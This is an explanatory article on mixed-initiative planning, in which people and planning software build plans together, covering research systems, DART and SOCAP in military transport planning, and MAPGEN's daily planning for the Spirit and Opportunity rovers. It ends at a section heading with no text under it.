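# Mixed-initiative planning: people and AI systems planning together, from DART to the Mars rovers

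## What mixed-initiative planning is and where it came from

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a software system build a plan together, and either can propose, change or reject steps. The software, called a planning system, proposes, completes, checks or repairs a plan. The practice took shape in the 1990s, largely in a research programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Military staffs have since used it to plan the movement of troops and supplies, and NASA teams have used it to plan the daily activities of Mars rovers.

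### How a planning system finds a plan

A planning system takes in a starting state, a set of goals, a list of possible actions and some constraints. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as a time window or a fuel limit. Meeting a preference makes a plan better, but a plan can be acceptable without meeting it. The system outputs a set of actions, with enough ordering among them to get from the starting state to the goals without breaking a constraint.

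In the simplest textbook version a state is a set of facts, and each action *a* carries three lists: the facts that must hold before it, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Carrying out *a* in state *s* then gives the new state

*s′* = (*s* \ delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

and a plan is a sequence of actions, each allowed in the state where it comes up, whose final state contains all the goals.

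In the 1990s, several research groups tested their systems on an invented island, Pacifica. In the version in Drabble and Tate's *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, people in three towns (Abyss, Barnacle and Calypso) must reach the capital, Delta, by truck or helicopter, and fuel on the island is limited. Driving truck 1 from Delta to Abyss requires truck 1 to be at Delta. The action deletes that fact and adds the fact that truck 1 is at Abyss.

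The planning system finds its sequence by search. Some planners start from the initial state, apply one action after another, and back up when they get stuck. Most planners since the mid-1970s search among unfinished plans instead. They begin with a rough plan, pick a problem in it (a step too vague to carry out, say, or two steps that interfere), and fix it by adding detail or an ordering. Either way, the possibilities multiply fast. With two trucks and two helicopters, there are four ways to serve each town, so there are 4³ = 64 ways to serve three towns and more than a million (4¹⁰) to serve ten. These counts leave out the order of the trips and whether the fuel lasts. Constraints help because one failed fuel check can rule out every plan that begins with the same trips.

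Scheduling is closely related to planning. A planner works out which actions to take, while a scheduler assigns times and resources to actions that someone has already chosen. Real evacuations need both, and many planning systems do some of each.

### Where pressing the button fails

If people give planning software their goals and simply carry out the plan it returns, the plan may fail because the software lacks facts that they know. Suppose the planning system on Pacifica sends truck 1 to Abyss, but the human planner has just heard by phone that half the people waiting there are hospital patients who cannot travel in a truck. The system's model contains no facts about patients, so the plan passes all the software's checks but won't work. The human planner can add the missing fact and run the search again, but the new plan may change everything, including the Barnacle flight that the pilots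 have already agreed to.

More careful modelling does not get rid of the problem. In a paper for the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* that Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan organised in 2005, Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens observe that some features of a problem are so specialised that modellers forget them until they see a "solution" that violates one. Other features do not fit the formal language, or have too many variants to be worth writing down. The three researchers add that an operator who must answer to other people for a plan has to be able to explain it, and that where the stakes are high a person should scrutinise and approve the plan before anyone acts on it. A bare list of actions is not enough for either purpose. In *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems*, Gil and Myers (2001) similarly concluded from the field's move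 out of artificial problems into space, industry and the military that successful systems needed much more than automatic plan generation.

Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott described the alternative in an early and influential paper, *Issues in the Development of Human-Computer Mixed-Initiative Planning* (1996). They define the aim of mixed-initiative planning as combining human and machine strengths to build effective plans faster and more reliably. In their view, people are better at formulating the task, deciding which information is relevant, estimating uncertain quantities and some kinds of spatial reasoning. Machines are better at searching systematically once the task is well defined and at keeping track of many interacting constraints.

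That describes how talents are divided between the two sides, but not how they work on the same plan. Kirkpatrick and colleagues set a stricter test for the wider class of optimisation systems: the person's and the software's contributions must differ in kind, interleave and converge on one solution. Typing in goals and collecting a finished plan does not meet that test.

Tecuci, Boicu and Cox (2007), in *Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning*, offer a frame for comparing such systems, and three of their aspects matter most for planning:

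- **Task:** which parts of the work does the person do, and which does the software do?
- **Control:** who can start a step, and who can overrule one?
- **Awareness:** what can each side tell about what the other is doing, and why?

In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, Bresina and Morris (2007) ask these three questions about MAPGEN, the planning system for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The questions apply equally well to the military systems and the early research prototypes.

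### The Planning Initiative

Stephen Cross of DARPA proposed the research programme in May 1990. Its subject was crisis action planning, which means working out quickly how to respond to an emergency that calls for military intervention. Its official name was the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative (DARPA dropped the D from its name for a few years), but most people called it the Planning Initiative. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, his preface to the programme's collected papers, puts its funding at about $66 million over three phases of projects from 1989 to 1998, a period that starts before Cross's proposal.

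The organisers worried that university researchers would solve problems no military planner had, so they divided the work into three tiers. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report of BBN Systems and Technology, one of the main contractors, describes them. Universities did most of the basic research. Industrial laboratories combined the results in "technology integration experiments". These led to integrated feasibility demonstrations, larger systems that had to work on an operational problem and could become prototypes backed by military users. The first of the four demonstrations was DART, a tool for transport planning. The second, SOCAP, generated plans with SIPE-2, a planner from the research institute SRI International. The third, TARGET, let several people plan together, and the fourth was a tool for planning air campaigns.

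Much of the effort went into building shared data and tools. Most of the researchers had never seen a military transport problem, so BBN and its partner ISX collected sample data and descriptions of the domain and put them in a shared repository with software tools. In May 1993 they released a testbed on which planners from different laboratories could exchange plans in a common language. One working group kept a roadmap to hold the research to operational needs. The 1991 version listed hierarchical planning and constraint-based scheduling under 1992, and interactive planning, visualisation and explanation only under 1994. The programme set out to automate planning, and the human planner's role became a separate research topic somewhat later.

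### O-Plan: two decision-makers and a checker

Austin Tate's group at Edinburgh built O-Plan, which gave the person and the software the same standing. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* treats a plan as a set of constraints on how the plan may still develop. Planning means adding or relaxing constraints until nothing is left open. An agenda lists the outstanding issues. Either side may take an item if authorised, and either may post one for the other to handle. Both must change the plan through the same kind of software module, which keeps it consistent and can record who was responsible for what.

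A constraint manager sits underneath. It works out how each choice affects time, resources and so on, and reports conflicts. Tate insists that it never makes decisions, because if it quietly repaired the conflicts it found, neither the person nor the decision-making part of the software could easily keep track of who was changing the plan.

So who is in control in O-Plan depends on the task, and Tate distinguishes four kinds. People normally set the mission and compare the options. The software normally picks the next agenda item, using preset priorities that a person can override. Both people and the software can make choices about the main contents of the plan. The software runs detailed constraint calculations automatically, and a person helps only to speed them up.

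The group's demonstration on Pacifica shows the middle ground. O-Plan could plan the evacuation unaided. In the scripted version, the user chooses ground transport for Abyss and names the truck, chooses a helicopter for Barnacle but lets the software decide which one, and chooses ground transport for Calypso, where the software should pick the truck still free. Drabble and Tate report that the joint run needed considerably fewer problem-solving cycles than the automatic one. This is weak evidence for working together, because cycles measure the computer's effort and any sensible choice made from outside will narrow the search. Later in the script, two conditions in the plan fail. The software cannot repair the plan and must switch to an alternative, and the user tells it to continue.

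### TRAINS and TRIPS: planning by conversation

James Allen's group at the University of Rochester started from dialogue. People who plan together interrupt each other, change their minds and refer back to "the helicopter plan", and the group wanted software that could handle such conversations. Their TRAINS systems dealt with railway routing. In TRAINS-95, a user looked at a map of cities and engines and planned efficient routes to get trains to certain destinations, speaking or typing ordinary English.

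*A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, by Allen, Miller and colleagues, describes a route planner that they deliberately made weak. It could not find a route of more than four hops unless the user named a city on the way, and when it found several routes it chose one at random. One user asked for a train from Detroit to Washington through Toledo and Pittsburgh. The system drew the route and warned that winds at two cities would add five hours. The user objected and asked for Cincinnati instead. The speech recogniser turned "No" into "Now" and garbled "Cincinnati", but the system still showed the corrected route on the map. It was designed to make such recoveries possible. When a request was ambiguous, the system picked one reading and acted on it, because its designers believed that people could correct a visible mistake more easily than answer a stream of questions.

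Sixteen people then tried the system after minimal training, working through tasks by speech and by keyboard. The recogniser got about 30% of words wrong, but the spoken sessions still took only 68% as long as the typed ones. When participants could choose for the last task, 12 of the 16 chose speech. *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation* (Stent and Allen, 1997) reports that each task called for three trains in three cities, with delays at three places on the map and one route longer than four hops, so that the planner could not finish alone. Average times fell from 371 seconds on the first task to 174 on the fourth, then rose to 274 on the fifth.

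The study carefully tested a dialogue system and showed that untrained people could build a plan with software that misrecognized almost a third of their words. It did not establish whether a person and a planner make better plans than a good planner alone, because it compared speech with typing and used a planner that its designers had deliberately weakened.

The follow-up had less encouraging results. TRAINS-96 added realistic distances and times and made routes easier to modify, and sixteen new people used it. Of 64 scored dialogues, 17 ended with the goals unmet. In six of these, the person never met all the goals. In seven, the person had a plan that met them but lost it while trying to change a route. In the remaining four, the person believed the plan was right. In the last eleven cases, people could change the plan freely but seem not to have fully understood how their changes affected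 it.

Rochester's next system, TRIPS, used a new scenario in which a hurricane was approaching Pacifica. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson argue that a planner that only turns goals into complete plans is not much use to someone who adds goals one at a time and suggests fragments of solutions. They consider it most important that people can develop a plan incrementally, making a few decisions about one part before they consider the rest. The plan should also be stable, changing as little as possible when the user adds a constraint. Recomputing the best plan at every turn could change the whole plan, and the person would lose track of it.

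TRIPS therefore keeps the objectives, the abstract plan, a concrete "straw" plan and the expected course of events as separate layers, because different remarks affect different layers. If the user cancels a truck to Abyss, the people there still need rescuing and the software must find another way. If the user says to forget about the people at Abyss, the software drops the goal itself. Unless the wording suggests otherwise, the software first tries to interpret a remark as extending the current solution, then as modifying it, and finally as introducing a new goal. The designers gave up the usual requirement that a planner find a plan whenever one exists. They required only that the software be able to represent, check and extend a good plan when the person supplied one.

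### PASSAT: the person sketches

SRI's PASSAT gives the human planner a larger role. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes a system designed with special operations missions in mind, where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge beforehand. The user writes an outline, with some tasks detailed and others barely named. The software looks for ways to expand it into a full plan, using a library of templates that hold standard procedures and past cases. If no legal expansion exists, it identifies the problem and proposes repairs for the user to choose from.

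Unlike most planners of its time, PASSAT treats its templates as guidelines. When a choice comes up, such as where to land, the software lists the values that satisfy every constraint, but the user may enter a different one. A violated constraint stays on the agenda until the user tells the software to disregard it. Myers and colleagues give good reasons for doing so: the user may have newer information, find the rule too strict for the situation, or want to see what would follow. Users can also set policies, such as a limit of three landing zones per plan. The software treats these as preferences and flags violations without treating them as final. The paper describes a design and reports no trial with users, so it gives no evidence of how often people override constraints wisely.

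### Should the machine lead or assist?

These designs reflected a widespread disagreement in computing in the 1990s. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, describes well-publicised debates between people who wanted software agents to take over users' tasks entirely and people who wanted better graphical interfaces that left users in control.

The argument for letting the machine lead in planning is based on scale. Ferguson and colleagues, in their workshop introduction, describe manual planning by large expert teams as slow, costly and prone to error, problems that get worse as the scenarios grow. If the machine's model is good, a person who insists on choosing each truck mostly adds delay. The argument for having the machine assist a person instead is that its model has gaps and that people are responsible for the decisions. *Using Planning to Adapt to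 Dynamic Environments*, a paper from Edinburgh, rejects black-box solutions for many situations where human responsibility is paramount. *Implementing Hierarchical Agent-Human Teamworks* makes the same objection for military, rescue and long space missions, where a bad decision can kill people.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since much depends on how complete the model is, and that varies from one part of a plan to the next. Fuel arithmetic, for example, is much easier to model completely than the condition of the people waiting at Abyss. A system that assists can also speak up without being asked. The collaborator that Ferguson and Allen (2007) describe has grounds to do so because it reasons about whether what everyone is doing will solve the problem. O-Plan made authority adjustable, from filling in the details of a person's outline to planning automatically with an occasional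 question. But Ferguson and colleagues still wrote in 2005 that few successful mixed-initiative systems had reached the field, and most of the argument until then had drawn on prototypes, invented islands and toy railways.

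## DART in the Gulf War and the military planners that followed

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, was the Planning Initiative's first demonstration, and within months military staffs were using it in the Gulf War. It helped them get troops, vehicles and supplies where they were needed on time.

### Transport planning before DART

When US forces deploy, planners use a database called a TPFDD (time-phased force and deployment data) to list everything that has to move. As Bates, Ellard and colleagues explain in *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning*, each unit's planned movement has three legs, from its origin to a port of embarkation, then to a port of debarkation, and then to its destination. The unit's record holds these places, the means of transport and several dates, including the earliest and latest days it may reach the port of debarkation.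 Developers worked with an unclassified copy that held about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records.

In a crisis, planners usually adapted a TPFDD that had been prepared for a hypothetical operation. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, write that creating or modifying a TPFDD often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. Planners had simulation models that estimated whether the available ships and aircraft could move everything a plan required, but after running a model they often had to wait days before they could change the plan in response. Berliner and colleagues mostly blame slow defence procurement. Military planners still lacked the workstations, relational databases and graphical displays that businesses and universities already had.

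### Autumn 1990

DART began as a testbed for research ideas. After Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States began sending forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield, the US Transportation Command, which plans and directs military transport, identified several urgent needs. BBN and its partners spent the autumn building software to meet them. The command published its concept of operations on 30 October 1990, and the user's manual and test report followed on 16 November. The Transportation Command and the US European Command used the software that winter.

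The developers' accounts differ on how much time DART saved. Berliner and colleagues write that the turnaround between simulating a plan and changing it fell from days to minutes. Bates and colleagues reported in 1991 that DART's workstations had cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Both can be true, since a full analysis involves many simulations and much thinking between them. But neither figure comes from a published trial, and the source for the second is a personal communication from Edward Walker of BBN.

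Bates and colleagues describe a version of DART close to the wartime one. It had one simulation model, RAPIDSIM, and editors for movement records, ports and transport assets. Berliner and colleagues give a fuller account of DART as it stood in December 1992, when it had a second model, the Prototype Feasibility Estimator (PFE).

### The working loop

In the 1992 version, the human planner chose a TPFDD and retrieved a set of movement requirements, such as all the units leaving through one port after a certain day. The planner could then edit them one at a time or in bulk. Ready-made queries checked for common mistakes, such as dates in the wrong order or cargo that could not go by air but was assigned to an aircraft.

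The planner then entered how many aircraft and ships of each type would be available, how much they could carry, the capacity of the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals would be open.

The planner then ran a simulation to check whether those ships and aircraft could deliver the list on time. The simulation used RAPIDSIM, an older model that had mainly served the Joint Staff. It worked through the requirements in order of priority, mostly by latest arrival date. For cargo going by sea, it compared the fastest free ship with part-loaded ships bound for the same port, and put as much as it could on whichever would arrive soonest. It repeated this until everything had moved or the simulated period ran out.

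PFE went day by day and followed dispatch rules. In an example from Berliner and colleagues, a ship that has just started loading sails only if it is at least 98% full. After two days 75% is enough, and after ten days the ship leaves with anything on board. The planner could change such settings before a run.

Graphs then showed how deliveries built up over time or how the load on a port compared with its capacity. The planner could save the run, change the plan or the situation, run the model again, and put the two results side by side.

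The models worked on a copy of the data. PFE could send changes back to the TPFDD, but only through the editor, where the planner could review a history of changes and undo any that were not yet final.

In an invented example, a plan calls for 9,000 tons of cargo to arrive at one airport by day 10, but the airport can handle only 600 tons a day. By day 10 it has taken in 10 × 600 = 6,000 tons, and the last load arrives on day 9,000 ÷ 600 = 15. More aircraft would not help, because they would all be waiting for the same airport.

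The planner has several ways out:

- Send 3,000 tons through a second airport, which would have to handle 300 tons a day.
- Find the crews and equipment to raise the first airport to 900 tons a day.
- Put the heaviest 3,000 tons on a ship, if one can leave early enough to arrive by day 10.
- Accept the delay, and decide which 6,000 tons the commander needs first.

Each of these takes a few edits and another run of the simulation, which will show whether the numbers work. But the simulation has no information about whether the host government will open the second airport or whether the force can manage without spare parts until day 15.

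### Was DART an AI planner?

The Association of American Universities still describes DART as an AI tool that DARPA developed. This fairly describes DART's origins, though not necessarily what it did in the war. An AI research programme paid for it, and its software included Lisp, the traditional language of AI research.

Berliner and colleagues state that the functions DART supported were "not new capabilities". Other systems already performed all the major ones in some fashion. DART put them on one fast workstation with a map, a mouse and a proper database. The developers intended to add a plan generator, FMERG, that would build a TPFDD from a schedule of major forces, but they had still not integrated it in December 1992, almost two years after the war.

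In DART, people wrote the plan and the software checked it. RAPIDSIM did assign cargo to ships, which is a kind of scheduling, but it followed a fixed rule and did not search for a better plan. Checking is enough to make DART a planning system, but the human planner had far more of the initiative, choosing what to change, when to run a model and what to do about the result.

Planners found it harder to know why a model had produced a particular result. In *Generic Tools for Transportation Planning and Scheduling*, Smith, Parra and Westfold (1995) write that the government's transport scheduling tools relied on models that few people understood, so users often did not trust the results. The three worked at the Kestrel Institute, a software research laboratory, and had built a rival scheduler called KTS. When they ran it against PFE on one test case, KTS was about five times as fast, and its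 sea schedule had 14% as much delay.

This is one test, run by the developers of the winning system, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone reading DART's graphs. If PFE showed cargo arriving late, the plan might need more shipping than was available, or PFE's dispatch rules might be scheduling the ships inefficiently. A planner who assumed the first could cut units that would have arrived on time with a better scheduler.

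### Did it repay 30 years of AI research?

The most famous claim about DART is that its use in one war paid for decades of AI research. The US Department of Commerce (1994), in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, wrote that DART had "reportedly" more than offset all of DARPA's spending on AI research over 30 years. Two years later, Tate cited the same report as saying that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI research over 30 years. That is a larger claim, because DARPA was the leading government sponsor of AI research but not the only one.

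Some accounts trace the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war. In an interview about those years (DARPA, 2007), Reis talked at some length about the agency's work for the Gulf War. He described a simulation that recreated a real tank battle, and an infrared beacon that his staff designed and sent to the Gulf in ten days, after an American missile had hit an American vehicle. He said the agency's response to the war was among the things he was proudest of, but he did not mention DART. The interview therefore doesn't support the claim, though he may well have made it on another occasion.

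None of these accounts contains a calculation. The summary of the Commerce Department report has no figure for what DART saved, no total for 30 years of spending and no source for the word "reportedly". It does put federal spending on AI research at about $150 million a year between 1989 and 1994, which comes to $450 million for 1989 to 1991 alone. For Tate's version to be true, DART would have had to save that amount plus the cost of the preceding decades, mostly in a few months of use.

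The evidence that DART saved planners' time is reasonably good, but the payback claim is a rumour that a government report repeated. Large savings are conceivable, because moving an army is expensive, but estimating them would require working out what the deployment would have cost with the older tools, which did the same jobs more slowly. The Commerce Department wrote that DART "solved the logistical nightmare" of moving US forces to the Saudi desert, but the developers built DART in response to needs that came up after the operation had begun, which limits how much credit it deserves. The department's more specific statement, that DART scheduled transport from Europe to Saudi Arabia, fits better with the European Command's use of it that winter.

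### SOCAP: software that proposes the plan

DART needed a list of movements to work on. SOCAP, which SRI International built for the Planning Initiative's second demonstration, started earlier in the process and generated courses of action, the candidate ways for a force to carry out its mission. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996) describes SOCAP's inputs as threat assessments, terrain analysis, available forces, goals and operational constraints.

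In the demonstration, the mission was to protect a country's territory. The human planner first chose a general strategy, such as a show of force or a full defence. SOCAP then added countering each enemy threat as a goal, and the next choices were which operations to use, which forces would carry them out and where in the country those forces would go. After that, SOCAP added the deployment, including intermediate stops and travel times. The planner could get a different course of action by making different choices.

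SOCAP passed its list of major forces to FMERG, the generator that DART's developers had not yet built into their system. FMERG added supporting units and their transport needs, and DART checked whether the whole force could arrive on time. A course of action that looked sound on the map could fail this check because there were not enough ships.

SRI had to rework SIPE-2, the planner inside SOCAP, before people could steer it properly. At first, users could not choose which goal it should work on next, so SRI added that option. SRI also made the display highlight any action that replanning had added or altered, so that a user who changed one assumption could see what else in the plan had changed.

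Some critics objected to the whole approach, arguing that officers do not devise operations by repeatedly breaking abstract steps into smaller ones, and that a system like SIPE-2 could not represent principles such as economy and unity of force. Bienkowski replies that they overlooked SOCAP's most promising features: it prepared complicated input for feasibility checks, answered "what if" questions and did the tedious detailed planning. This defence is reasonable, but it supports only SOCAP's value for working out the consequences of a strategy and does not address whether its strategies were any good.

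SRI demonstrated SOCAP in early 1992 at US Central Command in Tampa and at the Pentagon. By Bienkowski's own account, the demonstrations showed that the approach was feasible but did not show that it was operationally effective.

### A colonel and a black box

SRI then connected SOCAP to a tool that Air Force officers used to write air campaign plans. According to SRI's proposal, more than half the effort in a typical plan went into turning broad air objectives into specific tasks, and much of this was tedious. SOCAP would generate alternative sets of tasks and let the officers choose. It could also track how tasks depended on each other, such as when one attack relied on another to knock out air defences first.

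If a user's later selection conflicted with the dependencies of an earlier one, SOCAP ignored the later selection and displayed a warning. SRI's later system, PASSAT, let the user's choice stand. SOCAP's rule guaranteed a consistent plan, but it could keep the wrong choice if the officer had changed their mind for a good reason.

In March 1995 the team showed the combined system to two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in Washington. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, thought the display of links between tasks was useful. But he found the planner's actions hard to track and was not comfortable handing control of the process to a "black box". He wanted to know what criteria the software used to choose, and to see the costs and benefits of the alternatives. He also thought the commander's style should be able to influence the plan.

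Bienkowski got the impression that officers would accept even an automatic planner if it kept them informed in their own terms and let them override decisions they disliked. Her team decided to add explanations next, rather than more military knowledge. Her impression came from one meeting with two people, so it is weak evidence about officers in general. The team had also planned to compare the quality of SOCAP's plans with that of a human planner's, but Bienkowski reports no such comparison. Without one, there was no way to tell whether the colonel's caution would have led the Air Force to reject good plans or bad ones.

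Software that proposed schedules did better when the job was narrower. From August 1994, Smith and colleagues installed versions of ITAS, a scheduler that ran on a laptop, at the headquarters of the Pacific Air Forces in Hawaii, which had to schedule 26 C-130 cargo aircraft around the region. The most recent version assigned aircraft, aircrews, ground crews and parking space at the same time, and tracked how long each aircrew had been on duty. Duty hours and parking space are far easier to model than an enemy's intentions. The software appealed to the Air Force partly because it could capture what skilled schedulers knew before they retired or moved to another post.

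### Courses of action from current AI

The US military has since returned to software that drafts courses of action, now with language models. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in operational planning. Scale AI is the main contractor, and the first users were to be the Indo-Pacific Command and the European Command, which had also been among the first to use DART. The Association of American Universities notes that the Pentagon has also adopted the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for targeting and logistics.

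In a series of experiments called DASH, the Air Force has tested AI software on the faster decisions made by battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Major General Robert Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the software had produced more courses of action than people did, and much more quickly, but that not all of them were completely viable.

That result puts the burden on whoever checks the plans. If software writes ten options in the time a person needs to read one, and some of them will not work, the staff saves time only if it can find the bad ones quickly. SOCAP could send its transport problems to DART, a separate program whose assumptions a planner could inspect and change. A language model can write a convincing plan without any such check, so the officer approving it has to check it or take it on trust.

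## MAPGEN and the daily plans of Spirit and Opportunity

From January 2004, the Tactical Activity Planner on NASA's Mars rover mission used MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator, to plan each day for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. This person had to understand the software's plan well enough each day to defend it to a room of scientists and engineers.

### A plan for every sol

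Each rover could receive new commands every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The teams on Earth wanted the latest data before they planned, but had to finish in time to transmit the commands. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that this left 19.5 hours to study the previous sol's data, choose observations, build a detailed plan, and turn it into command sequences that engineers had checked.

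The scientists had only rough guidance on the resources available when they chose their observations. The process therefore encouraged them to request more than the rover could do, so that no capacity would be wasted. The human planner then combined their requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater, and fitted in as much as possible.

The plan also had to follow flight rules, which protect the rover and its instruments. A flight rule might forbid moving the arm while the rover is driving. Scientists and mission specialists then criticised the finished plan at an approval meeting and decided whether to accept it. The human planner had to sign off on the plan and answer their questions, so even a good plan was of little use if nobody could explain it.

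### An editor and a constraint reasoner

The mission required MAPGEN's developers to keep APGEN, an existing plan editor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), as the front end. APGEN stored activities at fixed times, simulated their effects on the rover's resources and highlighted broken flight rules. It could not represent constraints between activities or work out how to fix a problem, so the user changed the plan by hand and ran the check again, much as military planners did with DART.

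The developers added EUROPA, a constraint reasoner from NASA's Ames Research Center, as a back end to APGEN. Each program kept its own copy of the plan, and a synchroniser passed changes in both directions. In *MAPGEN Planner*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues (2003) give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With APGEN alone, a user could schedule it for 11:00 and would then get a warning, whereas MAPGEN would not let the user drag it past 10:30.

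A general model of the rover supplied some of the constraints, such as the need to have the computer on during a drive. The scientists supplied others for a particular sol, such as that two measurements must happen within ten minutes of each other. APGEN had no convenient way to enter the scientists' constraints, so the developers wrote a separate Constraint Editor. The software added more constraints as it planned. For example, if a flight rule forbade two activities to overlap, either order would satisfy the rule, and the search picked one and added it as a constraint.

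### Moving an activity

EUROPA treats the start and end of every activity as variables. A typical constraint limits the time between two of them:

*a* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *b*

A set of such constraints is a simple temporal network. One of the two points in a constraint can be a fixed moment, such as midnight, so the network can also represent clock times. It cannot represent "either before or after", so the search has to choose an order for activities that must not overlap. This restriction lets a standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, quickly find the earliest and latest possible value of every variable. Each value between those limits belongs to at least one schedule that meets all the constraints.

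Suppose a scientist wants three images of the sky, in a fixed order. All must start between 10:00 and 15:00, with at least 30 minutes between one start and the next. The second image cannot start before 10:30, because the first cannot start before 10:00, and so the third cannot start before 11:00. Working back from the other end, the third must start by 15:00, the second by 14:30 and the first by 14:00. The ranges are therefore:

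- First image: 10:00–14:00
- Second image: 10:30–14:30
- Third image: 11:00–15:00

A plan that leaves start times free within such ranges is a flexible plan. MAPGEN still has to show definite times on the screen, so it displays one of the many schedules the plan allows, say 10:00, 11:00 and 13:15. If the human planner drags the first image to 12:00, the second can no longer start at 11:00, and the software moves it to 12:30, the nearest time allowed. The third must now start at 13:00 or later, so it can stay at 13:15. If the human planner keeps dragging, the first image stops at 14:00, with the others at 14:30 and 15:00. MAPGEN's developers call this a constrained move.

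The third image stays in place because MAPGEN is designed to change the plan as little as possible. It keeps a reference schedule, updates it as the plan develops, and displays the closest schedule that satisfies the constraints. The designers of TRIPS had wanted the same stability. The reference schedule does not itself have to satisfy the constraints, so a human planner could sketch a rough arrangement of requests and have the software look for a workable plan close to it.

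A constrained move keeps the orderings the search has chosen. If the software has put arm work before a drive, dragging the arm work later pushes the drive later too. To put the arm work after the drive, the human planner uses a super-move, which suspends those orderings until the move is over. In a draft of their paper, Bresina and colleagues describe the super-move as a small piece of replanning. The software removes the activity from the plan, then searches for a plan that places it as close as possible to where the person dropped it. If the search fails, the plan stays as it was.

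MAPGEN always enforced constraints, but it searched for plans only when the human planner told it to and never prompted the planner for help. The planner could start any step but could not move an activity in a way that violated a constraint. PASSAT, by contrast, let its users override constraints.

### Three levels of automation

MAPGEN's users wanted to choose how much of the planning to hand over to the software. The "plan all" option left everything to the search. With "plan selected goals", the human planner picked several requests from the "hopper", a holding area for activities not yet in the plan, and the software fitted them into the existing plan. The planner had the most control with "place selected goals", which handled a single activity. The planner chose a rough time for it, and the software looked for a plan that put it as close to that time as possible.

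The search had to be quick, so the developers gave up the guarantee that it would find a place for every request that could fit. The software limited the computing effort it spent on each request according to the request's priority, and rejected the request if it reached that limit without finding a place. A longer search might have found room for some rejected requests.

"Plan all" produced plans that were close to optimal by its own measure, the number of observations, but human planners rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also tended to do badly on preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing, so a plan with one more observation could still be worse science.

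Instead, people often used "plan selected goals" several times in a row. Bresina and colleagues report that this gave a result similar to "plan all". Working step by step therefore seems to have affected the human planner's understanding of the plan more than the plan itself. Someone who had watched and adjusted the plan as it was built could answer questions about it. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful when a deadline is approaching.

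The developers give no counts of how often people used each operation, so "rarely" and "often" are their impressions. But they had built "plan all" and had little reason to play down its use. Colonel Plebanek had made a similar complaint about SOCAP.

### The gain in science

Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the science the rovers produced by 20% to 40%, according to a 2004 announcement carried by SpaceNews. The announcement attributes the figure to Kanna Rajan, who led the project, and the MAPGEN team, so the tool's developers were passing on an estimate by its users. It does not explain how the staff measured science or what they compared MAPGEN with. A fair test would have had one team plan a set of sols with MAPGEN and another plan the same sols with APGEN alone, but the announcement mentions no such test. Some gain is plausible, because the scientists always asked for more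 than would fit and planning by hand is slow.

The mission's long use of MAPGEN is better evidence that people found it useful. In *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, written five years after the landings, Barrett, Bass and colleagues at JPL (2009) credit the operations process and its tools with automating enough drudgery to prevent staff burnout. David E. Smith, a planning researcher at Ames who did not work directly on the mission, said more than ten years after the landings that MAPGEN was still in use (Bercher and Höller, *Interview with David E. Smith*). By then NASA had reused much of the technology for the Phoenix lander, the Curiosity rover and a lunar orbiter, LADEE. The reuse is especially good evidence, because NASA might have kept an imperfect tool on a running mission just to avoid the trouble of replacing it, a reason that would not apply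 to new missions.

### Explanations with hundreds of parts

For Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson was that the software needed to explain itself better, especially when it could not do what the human planner had asked. MAPGEN did have one kind of explanation, the nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Suppose that in the example with three images, the scientist adds that the first must start no earlier than 14:15. The nogood then has four members:

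- The first image starts at 14:15 or later.
- The second starts at least 30 minutes after the first.
- The third starts at least 30 minutes after the second.
- The third starts by 15:00.

With the two gaps, the third image cannot start before 15:15, 15 minutes too late. This nogood is minimal because dropping any one of its four constraints removes the conflict. A person can read the list and decide which constraint to give up.

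Human planners found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor. While they were building a plan, however, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used these nogoods, to debug the software. This was partly because MAPGEN started enforcing an activity's constraints before adding the activity to the plan. Those constraints often clashed with orderings that the search had chosen earlier without considering them. When the orderings involved small steps inside larger activities, the nogood included the whole breakdown of each activity. The human planner had never seen or chosen many of these constraints.

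The developers later worked on compressing nogoods. They first replaced an activity's internal steps with its total duration, if only the duration mattered. They then merged chains of durations and scientists' constraints, which the human planner should already know about, but kept these separate from the software's hidden ordering choices. On examples from the mission, the two steps typically made a nogood ten times shorter. A nogood of 300 constraints would still have about 30 parts, and some of the summaries might be puzzling, so the developers also wanted people to be able to expand any part on demand. The tool the mission was using had none of these features. Bresina and Morris later developed a method that both explains a conflict and recommends ways to resolve it (*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, 2006).

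### No preferences and no temporary violations

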